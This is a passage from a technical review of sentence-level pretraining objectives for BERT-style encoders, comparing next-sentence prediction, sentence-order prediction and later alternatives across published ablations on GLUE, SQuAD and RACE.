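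The 52.0% would be much stronger evidence if Lan and colleagues trained a new classifier on fixed representations, because it would mean that even a classifier trained on swapped pairs could not recover their order from *C*. Their conclusion that the NSP loss brings "no discriminative power" to SOP is consistent with either procedure.

### What the SOP network's scores add

The SOP network scored 78.9% on NSP, while the NSP network scored only 52.0% on SOP, though neither had been trained on the other's task. The same equations, under the same assumptions, imply that the SOP network rejected between 58% and 85% of the pairs from different documents. Lan and colleagues suggest that it detected their lack of coherence. For example, if "she" in the second segment refers to nobody in the first, a model that has learned to follow references could reject the pair without comparing topics.

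The exception in the released script could also explain the result. If it applied to the experiment's data, some of the SOP network's negative examples paired segments from different documents and had the same label as the swapped pairs. The network would then have been partly trained on NSP, and the comparison would be less one-sided than it looks. Rerunning the experiment without those examples would show how much of the 78.9% depends on them.

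The SOP network's score of 86.5% on its own task may also partly reflect an ability to recognise how passages begin. The passages in SQuAD and RACE are short, and most would fit whole into a 512-token input. The opening of the passage would then usually come at the start of the first segment in an unswapped pair and the second segment in a swapped pair. A network that recognises typical opening sentences could classify many of these pairs without following the text from one segment to the next. The score therefore shows that the network was sensitive to order, but it doesn't measure how well the network understood reference, cause or argument.

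Lan and colleagues had conjectured that NSP was ineffective mainly because it was too easy. But SOP was not much harder by their intrinsic scores, where the networks got 9.5% of NSP pairs and 13.5% of SOP pairs wrong. Networks that learned NSP had almost no success at SOP, while those that learned SOP were moderately successful at NSP. This asymmetry is better explained by a difference in what the tasks require than by a difference in difficulty.

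### What the sentence tasks did for downstream tests

Subtracting the published scores gives these differences, in percentage points:

| Test | NSP minus no sentence task | SOP minus no sentence task | SOP minus NSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1 / exact match) | −0.2 / 0.0 | +0.7 / +0.8 | +0.9 / +0.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 / exact match) | −0.9 / −0.7 | +1.9 / +1.8 | +2.8 / +2.5 |
| MNLI | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
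| SST-2 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| RACE | +0.6 | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| Average | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 |

Lan and colleagues report that SOP gained around 1 point on SQuAD 1.1, 2 on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.7 on RACE. These figures mix two baselines. The RACE figure is the gain over NSP, but the SQuAD 2.0 figure matches the gain over a model trained with no sentence task, and the gain over NSP there would be more than 2.5 points.

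NSP's small advantage over no sentence task comes entirely from SST-2, the sentiment test, whose inputs are single sentences. Devlin and colleagues' reasoning predicts the opposite. Without SST-2, the NSP network and the one with no sentence task both average 76.2, while the SOP network averages 77.6. NSP helped a little on RACE but hurt on SQuAD 2.0, where the model has to recognise when a passage does not answer the question. A network that had learned to accept any two texts on the same topic might do badly there, because the unanswerable questions are usually about the passage's subject. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the difference of 0.9 points may be too small to need explaining.

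Nobody has reported how many times each version was pretrained. Chen gives medians over five runs for the GLUE tests in this comparison, MNLI and SST-2. These were presumably five rounds of fine-tuning from the same pretrained network. If so, the medians would reduce the effect of chance in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. There is no similar statement for SQuAD or RACE, and the results have no error bars.

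Other experiments in the ALBERT paper give a rough idea of how much scores vary for no obvious reason. When Lan and colleagues increased the size of the stored word vectors from 128 to 256 in an otherwise unchanged ALBERT-base, the F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 0.9 points and the downstream average fell by 0.5. A further increase to 768 raised the average by 0.2. The paper also reports two MNLI scores, 82.0 and 81.6, for what appears to be the same SOP network, although the scores on the other tests match exactly. With the lower score, SOP has no advantage over NSP on MNLI. Compared with this variation, the differences between NSP and no sentence task are too small to interpret, but SOP's gains on SQuAD 2.0 and RACE are probably real.

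It is less certain that those gains came from learning to predict order. The two segments of an SOP pair nearly always come from one document, while half of the NSP pairs join unrelated texts. The SOP network may therefore have had better text for MLM, regardless of what its sentence task taught it. However, its MLM accuracy was the lowest of the three, at 54.0%, which counts against this explanation. Training a network on SOP's inputs, including the swapped ones, without the sentence loss would test this directly.

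The comparison also covers only the smallest model. ALBERT's largest version set records on GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, but Lan and colleagues report no results for a model of that size trained with NSP or without a sentence task, so the records do not show how much SOP contributed. Later researchers repeated the comparison in other settings and got less consistent results.

Lan and colleagues do not describe the input given to the network without a sentence task, a condition they call "XLNet- and RoBERTa-style" after two models whose developers had dropped NSP. The released script always produces two segments. If they used the same segment pairs as for NSP and left out only the sentence loss, the first column isolates the effect of that loss. If they used one long continuous passage instead, the network also had more connected text to learn from, so it differed from the NSP network in both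 input and loss.

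## Are models better or worse without next-sentence prediction?

Published results conflict. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT did worse on several downstream tasks when they trained it without next-sentence prediction (NSP). In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT under many settings and found that it did as well or slightly better without NSP.

The two groups probably removed different things. NSP adds a training loss, but it also changes the input. The network reads two shorter segments instead of one long continuous passage (a split context), and half the time the segments come from different documents. Devlin and colleagues seem to have removed only the loss, while Liu and colleagues removed both the loss and the split. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz later tested the two changes separately. They found that splitting the context makes the model worse, and that the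 NSP loss makes up for only part of the harm.

### The BERT ablation

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures what changes. Devlin and colleagues trained a second BERT-base on MLM alone and compared it with the standard one:

| Test | With NSP | Without NSP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 88.4 | 84.9 | −3.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 87.9 | −0.6 |
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 | −0.5 |
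| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 86.7 | 86.5 | −0.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 92.6 | −0.1 |

"BERT: Pre-training of Deep Bidirectional Transformers for Language Understanding" describes the drops on QNLI, MNLI and SQuAD after removing next-sentence prediction (NSP) as significant, but its table gives one score per test and no measure of chance variation. Only the QNLI drop is large. The paper also reports results for a model without NSP that could read only from left to right. This model scored 10.1 points lower on SQuAD than the two-way model without NSP, 9.0 lower on MRPC, and only 0.6 lower on QNLI. NSP therefore mattered more than two-way reading for QNLI, and much less for SQuAD and MRPC.

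Topic matching does not seem to explain the QNLI result. The wrong sentences in QNLI come from the same paragraph as the right ones, so comparing topics should not help much. The NSP loss may have taught BERT something else about matching two texts. It also directly trains *C*, the vector that the QNLI classifier uses, whereas MLM trains *C* only indirectly.

### RoBERTa's four input formats

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of preparing the input:

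- **Segment pairs, with NSP.** This is BERT's original format.
- **Sentence pairs, with NSP.** Each half is a single sentence. These inputs are much shorter, so the researchers put more of them in each batch to keep the number of tokens similar.
- **Full sentences, without NSP.** Each input is a continuous run of text of up to 512 tokens. If a document ends, the input continues with the next document after an extra separator.
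- **Document sentences, without NSP.** This is the same, except that an input never runs on into another document. Inputs near the end of a document can be shorter, and the batch size grows to compensate.

Every model had BERT-base's architecture and trained on the same books and Wikipedia text for a million steps. Unlike Devlin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not start with shortened inputs, and they chose new words to hide each time the network read a passage. The scores are medians over five random seeds, with F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest:

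| Format | NSP loss | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment pairs | Yes | 90.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Sentence pairs | Yes | 88.7 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Full sentences | No | 90.4 | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Document sentences | No | 90.6 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |
| Published BERT-base | Yes | 88.5 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 64.3 |

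The document-sentence model beat the segment-pair model on every test except SST-2, by a modest 0.2 to 1.4 points. On SQuAD 1.1, the document-sentence model was 2.1 points ahead of the published BERT, but the retrained segment-pair model, which still used NSP, was already 1.9 points ahead. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes to the training.

The comparison also leaves out QNLI, where Devlin and colleagues had found by far the largest benefit from NSP.

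### Two changes at once

None of the four formats keeps the segment pairs and drops the loss. The possible combinations are:

| Input | With NSP loss | Without NSP loss |
|---|---|---|
| Segment pairs | BERT; RoBERTa's segment pairs | BERT's ablation, if it kept the pairs |
| One continuous passage | Impossible, because NSP needs false pairs | RoBERTa's full and document sentences |

Let *S* be a model's score on some downstream test. The difference that Liu and colleagues measured then breaks down into two parts:

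$$S_{\text{continuous}} - S_{\text{pairs+NSP}} = \underbrace{\big(S_{\text{continuous}} - S_{\text{pairs}}\big)}_{\text{cost of splitting}} - \underbrace{\big(S_{\text{pairs+NSP}} - S_{\text{pairs}}\big)}_{\text{benefit of the loss}}$$

If Devlin and colleagues kept the segment pairs in their ablation, they measured only the benefit of the next-sentence loss. Their result is then compatible with RoBERTa's, as long as splitting the input into segments lowers scores by at least as much as the loss raises them. On MNLI, a benefit of 0.5 points from the loss in BERT and a net gain of 0.7 from removing both the loss and the pairs in RoBERTa would imply that splitting lowers the score by about 1.2 points. On SQuAD 1.1, the same calculation gives 0.8 points. Both estimates are rough because they combine models that the two groups trained differently.

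It is not certain that BERT's ablation kept the pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest it only as a possibility. Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019) state as fact in *SpanBERT* that the ablation was "still sampling two half-length sequences", but they cite no evidence. Five of the six SpanBERT researchers also worked on RoBERTa, so the two papers are not independent sources.

The best support for the idea that the ablation removed only the next-sentence loss is the BERT paper's statement that the models in it used "exactly the same pretraining data". Google's released script also prepares each pair, its label and its hidden words together, so the easiest way to run the ablation would have been to leave out the loss and change nothing else.

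### SpanBERT: longer passages or less noise?

SpanBERT is a variant of BERT trained to predict hidden runs of adjacent words. For a fair baseline, Joshi and colleagues first retrained two versions of BERT-large with its original masking. They trained one on pairs of segments with NSP and the other on single passages of up to 512 tokens without NSP. Like RoBERTa's comparison, this one changes both the input and the loss.

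| Test | Two segments, NSP | One passage, no NSP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 92.6 | 93.3 | +0.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 85.9 | 86.6 | +0.7 |
| Five other question-answering tests (average F1) | 78.6 | 79.7 | +1.1 |
| OntoNotes (which expressions refer to the same thing?) | 78.3 | 78.8 | +0.5 |
| TACRED (how are two marked names in a sentence related?) | 67.5 | 70.1 | +2.6 |
| MNLI | 87.2 | 88.0 | +0.8 |
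| QNLI | 93.0 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| RTE | 74.7 | 72.1 | −2.6 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 58.6 | 63.5 | +4.9 |
| GLUE average | 81.1 | 81.7 | +0.6 |

The version without NSP was better on most tests, including OntoNotes. Training a model to judge continuations might have been expected to help there, because reference is one of the relations that make a text coherent. RTE is an exception, but its scores vary a lot by chance because its training set is small. The two largest gains were on CoLA and TACRED, whose inputs are single sentences, so these gains cannot come from a better grasp of how two passages relate.

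Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison with SpanBERT's own masking, training for half as many steps. The single-passage version again scored higher, by 1.3 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.4 on the GLUE average, while the two versions scored almost the same on OntoNotes.

SpanBERT offers two conjectures about why models did better without next-sentence prediction. The network may benefit from longer passages, which let it learn relations between distant words. Or text from an unrelated document may add noise when the network predicts hidden words.

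RoBERTa's results offer some support for both explanations. With NSP still in place, replacing segment pairs with sentence pairs lowered scores by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues suspected that the network could no longer learn long-range dependencies. But sentence pairs are far shorter than BERT's segments, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting the input for NSP. Scores were also up to 0.8 points lower when inputs could continue into another document, as in the full-sentence format, than when they stopped at the end of one. Those inputs mix documents only where one ends, whereas half of all NSP inputs mix them.

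It is possible to estimate how much context NSP takes away. In a true pair, B follows directly on A, so the network still reads one continuous passage and loses nothing. In a false pair, a hidden word has only its own segment as related context. Suppose that an input has *T* tokens and that the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere, leaving *a* tokens in A. The related text available to an average token is then

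$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a^2 + (T-a)^2}{T}\right] = \frac{2T}{3}$$

For a 512-token input, this is about 341 tokens. The average over true and false pairs is five-sixths of the full length, or about 427 tokens. The loss of context is therefore smaller than "half-length" suggests, at least with BERT's random cuts. That makes it more plausible that noise from unrelated text causes some of the harm, but nobody seems to have tested the two causes separately. Training on shorter single passages could separate them, because it reduces the context without adding unrelated text.

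### XLNet: the loss added to paired inputs

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, trained a network to predict the words of a text one after another in a random order, so that it can use words from both sides. They kept BERT's two-segment input, with segments that may or may not come from the same document, but left out the NSP loss. In an ablation on the smaller model, they put the loss back:

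| Test | Without NSP | With NSP | Effect of NSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 66.66 | 66.76 | +0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 80.98 | 79.83 | −1.15 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (exact match) | 78.18 | 76.94 | −1.24 |
| MNLI | 85.63 | 85.32 | −0.31 |
| SST-2 | 93.35 | 92.89 | −0.46 |

These are medians of five runs. Yang and colleagues concluded only that NSP "does not necessarily lead to an improvement" in their setting, which is fair given how small the differences are.

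The XLNet ablation complicates the explanation of the BERT and RoBERTa results. As far as the description shows, both versions of XLNet read the same kind of paired input, so the comparison measures the effect of the NSP loss alone. Adding the loss should have helped, as it did in BERT, but it slightly hurt performance on most tests. XLNet may have had less to gain from NSP because it carries over a memory of earlier text from the same document, which could make up for some of the context that splitting removes, and because its main training task is different. Alternatively, the gains in BERT's ablation may have been partly due to chance.

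The pattern is most consistent on SQuAD 2.0, where the model trained with NSP scored about a point lower than the model trained without it in the XLNet, RoBERTa, SpanBERT and ALBERT comparisons. Devlin and colleagues did not include SQuAD 2.0 in their ablation.

### XLM is not an ablation

Liu and colleagues also list Lample and Conneau (2019) among the researchers who question whether NSP is necessary. In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau trained XLM, a multilingual model, on continuous streams of 256 tokens instead of sentence pairs. They did not train a version with NSP for comparison.

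"Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining" compares XLM, which was trained without next-sentence prediction, with Google's multilingual BERT on a multilingual version of MNLI. After fine-tuning on English examples only, XLM scored higher in all six languages for which both have results, by an average of 4.5 points. In English, XLM scored 83.2 and BERT scored 81.4. But XLM also had its own vocabulary, its own mix of training languages and a different way of choosing which words to hide. The result shows that a good multilingual model does not need next-sentence prediction, but it does not show how much removing the task contributed to XLM's higher scores.

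### Separating the split from the loss

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz filled the gap in RoBERTa's design by training three versions of BERT-base:

1. MLM on continuous text.
2. MLM on the split inputs that NSP requires, without the NSP loss.
3. MLM on the same split inputs, with the NSP loss.

The difference between the first two measures the cost of splitting, and the difference between the last two measures the benefit of the loss.

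The training text was again books and Wikipedia. The researchers dropped very short documents and cut long ones into pieces of about 1,024 tokens, which left 2.7 billion words, or 3.8 billion tokens. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens, or between two and three passes through the corpus, in inputs of at most 128 tokens. Training one model took about six days on four graphics processors, at 13 to 15 hours per billion tokens.

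They tested the models on eight GLUE tasks at intervals during training. For each task, they fine-tuned with three learning rates and kept the best result. They averaged the scores for the inference tasks (MNLI, QNLI and RTE) separately from those for the other five, which cover grammar, sentiment and similarity of meaning.

Splitting the context clearly lowered the scores, most of all on the inference tasks. With the context split, adding the NSP loss improved inference, especially early in training, but the benefit then stopped growing. On the other tasks, the NSP loss didn't help and may have hurt slightly. The model trained on continuous text kept improving until the end of training, while both models with split inputs improved less and less. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz concluded that splitting the context inherently limits what a language model can learn.

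They published the scores of the split model without the loss only as curves, so the two effects have no exact sizes. For the other two models, they give the final results:

| Task | MLM | MLM and NSP | Effect of NSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 80.3 | 79.9 | −0.4 |
| QNLI | 86.7 | 86.0 | −0.7 |
| RTE | 60.6 | 58.1 | −2.5 |
| SST-2 | 91.6 | 90.9 | −0.7 |
| CoLA | 51.5 | 48.3 | −3.2 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 88.0 | 87.1 | −0.9 |
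| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 84.9 | 84.0 | −0.9 |
| MRPC | 86.9 | 85.4 | −1.5 |
| Average | 78.8 | 77.5 | −1.3 |

To estimate how much of this could be chance, they trained the MLM model, the NSP model and a third model with several extra tasks five times each. The standard deviations of the average score were 0.198, 0.222 and 0.273, and they used the largest for all their experiments. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.39 (0.273 times the square root of 2), and a gap of 1.3 points is more than three times that.

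The repeated runs, however, give a smaller gap of 0.65 points, with the five MLM models averaging 78.13 and the five NSP models 77.48. MLM's headline score of 78.8 is higher than any of its five repeats, which ranged from 77.90 to 78.38, while NSP's headline score of 77.5 is typical of its repeats. The difference is still statistically significant (*p* = 0.0025 after correction for multiple tests), and the repeated runs imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.0 points. NSP lowered the average in this setup, but probably by about half as much as the headline scores suggest.

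The experiment was also small. The original BERT trained on about 137 billion tokens, nearly 14 times as many, so this experiment ended at what would be an early stage of BERT's training. Short inputs may also make splitting more harmful. By the same calculation as before, an average token in a false pair has about 85 tokens of related text in a 128-token input, compared with 341 in a 512-token input. BERT also used 128-token inputs for most of its training, but RoBERTa and SpanBERT used 512 throughout. Finally, the researchers report no repeated runs of the split model without the loss, so we don't know how much its curves vary by chance.

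### Why the loss could help and still not be worth having

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz suggest that a network has trouble learning the logical flow of text if only some of its inputs are continuous and it gets no signal about which ones. The NSP label provides that signal. A network that has learned to recognise an unrelated segment can ignore it when predicting the hidden words in the other segment.

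If this is right, the NSP loss partly offsets the harm that NSP's false pairs cause. Removing the loss but keeping the pairs would then make a model worse, as in BERT's ablation, while removing both would make it better, as in RoBERTa. The explanation also fits the finding that the loss helped most early on, since a network might eventually learn to detect unrelated segments from MLM alone.

All five studies used MNLI, which tests how two sentences relate, so it allows a direct comparison:

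| Study | Input of the model without NSP | Effect of NSP on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | Probably segment pairs | +0.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Segment pairs | −0.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | One continuous passage | −0.7 |
| Joshi and colleagues | One continuous passage | −0.8 |
| Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz | One continuous passage | −0.4 |

In all three studies where the model without NSP was trained on continuous text, it outperformed the model with NSP. The two studies that apparently kept paired inputs when they removed NSP had conflicting results on whether the loss helps. There is therefore stronger evidence that continuous text without NSP works better than paired inputs with NSP than there is that the NSP loss helps when inputs are paired.

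### How much of the failure comes from the shortcut?

NSP failed in two ways, and the topic shortcut is a good explanation for only one of them.

Models trained with NSP did worse than models trained on MLM alone. Most of this harm seems to have come from splitting the context, because scores had already fallen when Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz split the inputs without adding the NSP loss. A shortcut can make a training task useless, but a useless task would mainly fail to improve the model, not make it worse. On non-inference tasks, the loss itself may also have done a little harm.

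The NSP loss also brought too little benefit to make up for the split, and the shortcut may well be responsible. A network that can satisfy the loss by comparing topics would soon learn little more from it, so the benefit would level off, as it did in the experiment. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz mention this as a possible reason. But they did not vary how well topic alone predicted the correct answer, and the benefit could also have levelled off because the network was learning the same things from MLM.

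We cannot calculate what percentage each cause contributes. That would require exact scores for the split model, and another model with equally split inputs whose false segments share a topic with A. Such a model would be hard to keep comparable, because taking the false segment from another document both creates the topic cue and puts unrelated text into the input for MLM. Changing the source of the false segments would therefore change both.

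### Encoders in 2025 and 2026

Which part of NSP does the harm makes little difference to someone building a model, because the loss can't be used without false pairs. The practical choice is between using both and training on continuous text without NSP, and the direct comparisons favour continuous text. Recent work on encoders (models that, like BERT, turn text into representations instead of writing it) also uses continuous text without NSP.

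*Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025) describes encoders for patent texts based on ModernBERT, a redesigned BERT. They were trained on MLM alone, with 30% of the tokens hidden instead of BERT's 15%. The paper omits NSP because earlier work, including RoBERTa, had found "minimal downstream performance improvement". Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz reached a stronger conclusion, that NSP is harmful.

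*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compares two ways to continue training ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT. One uses MLM throughout, and the other switches to predicting each next word for a phase, then returns to MLM. Neither trains the model to judge pairs of segments. *NeoBERT* (2025), which presents another redesigned encoder, also describes MLM as the objective of an encoder's self-supervised pretraining.

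Some models are still trained on pairs of texts. *BidirLM* (2026) describes how to turn text-generating models into encoders using two forms of masked prediction and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss pulls together the representations of two sequences that mean the same thing and pushes apart those that do not. Its negative examples include other sequences from the same batch and "hard" ones, chosen to be difficult to tell from the right answer. Unlike next-sentence prediction, this loss trains the network to recognize equivalent texts.

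## Do objectives that hide the topic cue work better?

Objectives that hide the topic cue sometimes work better, but the improvement is smaller than the shortcut argument would suggest. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several tasks that a model cannot solve just by comparing topics. Some clearly beat next-sentence prediction (NSP) in direct comparisons, but their advantage over masked language modelling (MLM) alone is smaller and less certain. In the broadest comparison, the best single task was one that a model could probably solve largely by topic.

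### What each task does to the topic cue

Sentence-order prediction (SOP) removes the topic cue, because both segments always come from the same passage. Researchers have tried four other approaches:

- **Three-way prediction.** The model decides whether segment B comes directly after A, comes directly before it, or belongs to another document. Xu and colleagues proposed this task, and StructBERT, a 2020 model by some of the same researchers, also uses it.
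- **Sentence distance.** The model decides whether two segments are adjacent, come from separate parts of one document, or come from different documents. This is one of the tasks used to train ERNIE 2.0, a model from 2019.
- **Same-document distractors.** The model picks the passage that stands at a given distance from another, and some of the wrong candidates come from the same document. Iter, Guu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models*, called their version CONPONO.
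- **Unshuffling.** The model puts the shuffled sentences of a passage back in order. Lee, Hudson and colleagues (2020), in *SLM*, used this task.

Each task could use this four-sentence text: (1) "Ines planted a lemon tree in a pot." (2) "It flowered the next spring." (3) "A late frost killed the blossom." (4) "She moved the pot indoors."

| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way prediction | A is sentence 2 and B is sentence 1 | "Previous" |
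| Sentence distance | A is sentence 1 and B is sentence 4 | "Same document, not adjacent" |
| Same-document distractors | Sentence 1, the distance "two places later", and as candidates sentences 2, 3 and 4 plus several from other documents | Sentence 3 |
| Unshuffling | The sentences in the order 3, 1, 4, 2 | The order 1, 2, 3, 4 |

To see how much topic still helps, imagine a model that can always tell whether two passages come from the same document but knows nothing else. In the three-way task, with equally common labels, it gets every unrelated pair right and has to guess between "next" and "previous" for the rest. Its accuracy is 67%, and its average loss is two-thirds of ln 2, or 0.46 nats. The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

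| Task | Loss when guessing | Loss with a perfect topic check | Accuracy from topic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSP | 0.69 | 0 | 100% |
| Three-way prediction or sentence distance | 1.10 | 0.46 | 67% |
| CONPONO (3 distractors from the same document, 28 from others) | 3.47 | 1.39 | 25% |
| SOP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Unshuffling four sentences | 3.18 | 3.18 | 4% |

Topic still helps in the three-way, distance and distractor tasks, but a model has to learn something else to reduce the loss further. Topic is slightly more useful in the distance and distractor tasks than the figures show, because neighbouring passages usually have more in common than distant ones.

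### Three-way prediction and its baseline

Xu and colleagues trained BERT-base with the three-way task in place of NSP. The average score on the GLUE test sets rose from 79.6 to 80.4. About half of that gain comes from RTE, the task with the smallest training set, where the score rose from 66.4 to 70.2. A second version also counted sentences two places away as "next" or "previous", with a target probability of 0.8 instead of 1. It averaged 81.0.

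The choice of baseline makes these gains hard to interpret. The BERT scores in the GLUE comparison match the published ones on every test, so Xu and colleagues probably did not retrain BERT with NSP under their own settings. Retraining can make a large difference. On SQuAD 1.1, the three-way model's F1 score was 90.5, 2.0 points above the published BERT, but Liu and colleagues got 90.4 when they retrained BERT with NSP for RoBERTa. On SQuAD 2.0, using Liu and colleagues' retrained model as the baseline would reduce the gain from 3.3 points to 0.9.

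Xu and colleagues withdrew the paper from the ACL 2020 conference, according to a footnote that gives no reason. One of the paper's tables, which shows the effect of swapping the two sentences of a pair during fine-tuning, also appears to contain an error. BERT scores 91.5 in the row labelled MNLI and 84.4 in the row labelled QNLI, but the paper's main results give it 84.6 on MNLI and 90.5 on QNLI, so the two labels are almost certainly the wrong way round. If so, swapping the sentences lowered BERT's score by 0.5 points on QNLI and 0.4 on MNLI, while the three-way model's scores changed by only 0.1. Either way, the three-way model was less sensitive to input order.

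HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests the shortcut more directly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published it in 2019 to catch models that judge inference by matching words. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer saw the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. Models are trained on MNLI and then tested on HANS without further training. Xu and colleagues' model was 20 points more accurate than BERT on pairs that swap subject and object, and about 2.6 times as accurate across all the HANS pairs where the words match but the inference fails.

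One would hope for this result from a task whose "next" and "previous" examples contain the same words but have different labels. However, the HANS result comes from the version with more distant sentences and softened labels, so it does not show how well the simple three-way task works. The baseline is also a BERT trained with NSP. If NSP had made BERT rely more on word matching, replacing it with almost anything might have helped.

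### Distance and same-document distractors

ERNIE 2.0's results are weak evidence about the sentence-distance task, because its developers combined seven tasks and, according to Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz, did not report what any single task contributed. In a comparison compiled by Lee and colleagues, its base version scored 84.0 on GLUE, against 81.7 for BERT-base. (The same BERT averaged 79.6 above. Its average is higher here mainly because one test, QQP, is scored by accuracy instead of F1.)

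CONPONO had a better control. The network reads an anchor of four sentences and has to identify the three-sentence passage that stands at distance *k* from it. It chooses from 32 candidates: the right one, three others from the same document, and 28 from elsewhere. Let *c* be the network's vector for the anchor and *t<sub>j</sub>* its vector for candidate *j*, which it reads together with the anchor. If candidate 1 is the right one, the loss is

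$$L_k = -\log\frac{\exp(t_1^{\top} W_k\, c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{32}\exp(t_j^{\top} W_k\, c)}$$

The network learns a separate matrix *W<sub>k</sub>* for each distance. A passage that is correct for "one place later" is wrong for "two places later", although its topic is the same.

Iter and colleagues started from the released BERT-base and continued training with this loss and MLM. For comparison, they gave a second copy of BERT the same amount of extra training with SOP. They froze both networks and trained small classifiers on the networks' representations for DiscoEval, a set of seven tests about the role of a sentence in its text. CONPONO averaged 63.0 and the SOP model 60.6. The original BERT, which had no extra training, scored 57.7.

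About 70% of CONPONO's advantage over SOP comes from two tests of sentence order, which closely resemble CONPONO's training task. Results on other tests were mixed. The SOP model scored higher on RTE (71.1 against 70.0), while CONPONO scored higher on COPA (69.0 against 67.0), where a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

Iter and colleagues also varied how far a passage could be from the anchor. When they limited the distance to one place before or after it, the DiscoEval average fell to 59.3, below the SOP model. This version is close to three-way prediction, since the candidates are the next passage, the previous one and unrelated text. Allowing a distance of two places raised the average to 63.1, and allowing three or four gave no further improvement. These results suggest that adding unrelated passages to an ordering task did not help by itself, and that the gain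 came from also having to tell near neighbours from slightly more distant ones.

### Unshuffling

Lee and colleagues gave their model inputs of up to 20 sentences and shuffled the sentences in half of the training batches. A marker in front of each sentence produces a vector that represents it. A small decoder then picks the sentences one at a time in what it predicts to be their original order. At step *i*, its probabilities are

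$$P_i = \mathrm{softmax}(w_i C^{\top})$$

where *C* contains the vectors at the markers and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the decoder's output so far. The decoder has no access to the vectors of individual words, so anything it needs to know about a sentence has to be in that sentence's marker vector.

The model scored 85.0 on GLUE, 3.3 points above BERT-base, but it had trained for three million steps instead of one million. Lee and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between models they trained themselves for the same number of steps. Over SQuAD and four GLUE tests, unshuffling averaged 88.0, while MLM alone averaged 85.9. Only part of this gain comes from learning to predict order. Among models that always read shuffled text with sentence markers, adding the reordering loss raised the average from 86.6 to 87.7. The markers and the shuffling seem to account for much of the rest.

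Lee and colleagues found that shuffling sentences helped even without a sentence task. A model trained with MLM on text with shuffled sentences had an F1 score of 80.5 on SQuAD 2.0, against 79.4 for one trained with MLM on normal text. They concluded that BERT makes little use of a text's sentence-level structure. If so, an ordering task could teach something that MLM does not, which fits Lan and colleagues' conjecture that MLM teaches more about topic than about coherence.

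### Fourteen tasks under the same conditions

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own proposal, each with a different training setup. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz instead added 14 tasks to MLM one at a time, using the same model, text and amount of training. The table shows the results for the tasks most relevant here, with the three inference tests averaged in the second column:

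| Task added to MLM | MNLI, QNLI and RTE | CoLA | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 51.5 | 78.8 |
| NSP | 74.7 | 48.3 | 77.5 |
| Sentence distance | 76.7 | 47.7 | 78.7 |
| Three-way prediction | 79.2 | 42.2 | 79.0 |
| Sentence ordering (SOP) | 78.7 | 44.1 | 79.1 |
| TF-IDF prediction | 77.9 | 46.7 | 79.4 |
| Quick Thoughts variant | 77.9 | 55.6 | 80.3 |

In TF-IDF prediction, the model estimates a score for how characteristic each word is of its document. The score is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in the rest of the corpus.

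Three-way prediction and SOP improved inference more than any other task, mostly because of RTE, where they scored 68.2 and 66.1 against 60.6 for MLM alone. But they did much worse on CoLA, the grammar test, so the two effects nearly cancel out in the overall average.

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz list both tasks among those that outperform MLM, but neither meets their criterion for a clear improvement, an average two standard deviations above the baseline, or about 79.35. However, SOP gains about one point instead of 0.3 when compared with the average of the repeated MLM runs, 78.13. The case for SOP over MLM alone therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

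Both tasks beat NSP more clearly, although the labels may not be the only reason. Half of NSP's inputs contain unrelated text, compared with a third for three-way prediction and none for SOP. Splitting the context lowered scores in the same study, so some of the advantage probably comes from better inputs for MLM.

### Why did a topic-based task do best?

The Quick Thoughts variant is a version of Logeswaran and Lee's method for BERT. Half of each batch consists of passages and the other half of their continuations. The network reads every passage separately, and for each passage in the first half the model has to find the continuation among all those in the second half. With the batch size of 128, that means 64 candidates. It compares passages by the cosine similarity of their classification vectors *u* and *v*:

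$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \cos(v,u)$$

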